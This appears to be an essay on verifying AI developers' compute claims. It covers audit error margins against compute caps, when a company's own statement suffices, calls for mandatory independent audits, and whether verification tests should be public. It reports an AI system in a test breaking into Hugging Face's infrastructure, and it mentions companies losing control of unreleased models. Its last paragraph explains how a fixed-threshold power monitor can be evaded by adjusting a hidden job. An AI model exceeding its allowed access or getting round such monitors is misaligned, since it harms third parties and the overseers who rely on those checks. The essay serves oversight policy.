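Light evidence can be enough when a violation would make a large difference to what is measured. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log the GPU-hours of every workload and publish how they divide their computing power. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share used to improve capabilities from 66% to 20%. They argue that basic logs would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's computing power, a company still using 66% couldn't pass it off as 20%. On 100,000 GPUs, however, 6% is 6,000 GPUs, which could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. The audited logs would therefore be almost worthless for verifying a cap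 of 10²⁵ operations on any single run, even though they would be good evidence of a slowdown.

A company's own statement is enough in a few situations. A developer that reports using more than 10²⁵ operations to train its model takes on extra duties, so a regulator has little reason to demand proof. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ avoids those duties and should have to show its records. A statement may also be enough if customers can easily check it or little depends on it, as with Fernhill's claim that its assistant usually answers within ten seconds.

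The case against relying on such statements more widely is partly about motives. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups told Senate leaders that companies hadn't been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. They argued that companies decide how far voluntary commitments go, and that audits should be mandatory and independent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* partly addresses these concerns by publishing figures on how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several organisations verify such figures, with access like that of its own risk teams. But it can still decide how much access to give them and when to end it.

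Honest companies can be wrong too. Taylor describes how a system using OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure during a test in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it, but OpenAI took another five days to realise that its own test was the cause. During those days, OpenAI could have sincerely but wrongly stated that its tests had harmed nobody, so an independent check would have been valuable even to a regulator who fully trusted the company.

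Taylor also wants the government to publish its tests so that others can repeat them. Critics object that this would show cheaters what to avoid, and Taylor replies that the algorithms protecting federal computers are also public. The comparison holds for random reruns, because Fernhill can know the whole procedure and still not know which letters the beacon will select. It is less convincing for a power monitor with a fixed threshold, because an operator with a copy of the monitor can keep adjusting a hidden job until it no longer sets off the alarm. For that kind of check, the verifier may have to publish the error rates and let a few trusted laboratories repeat the test in private.
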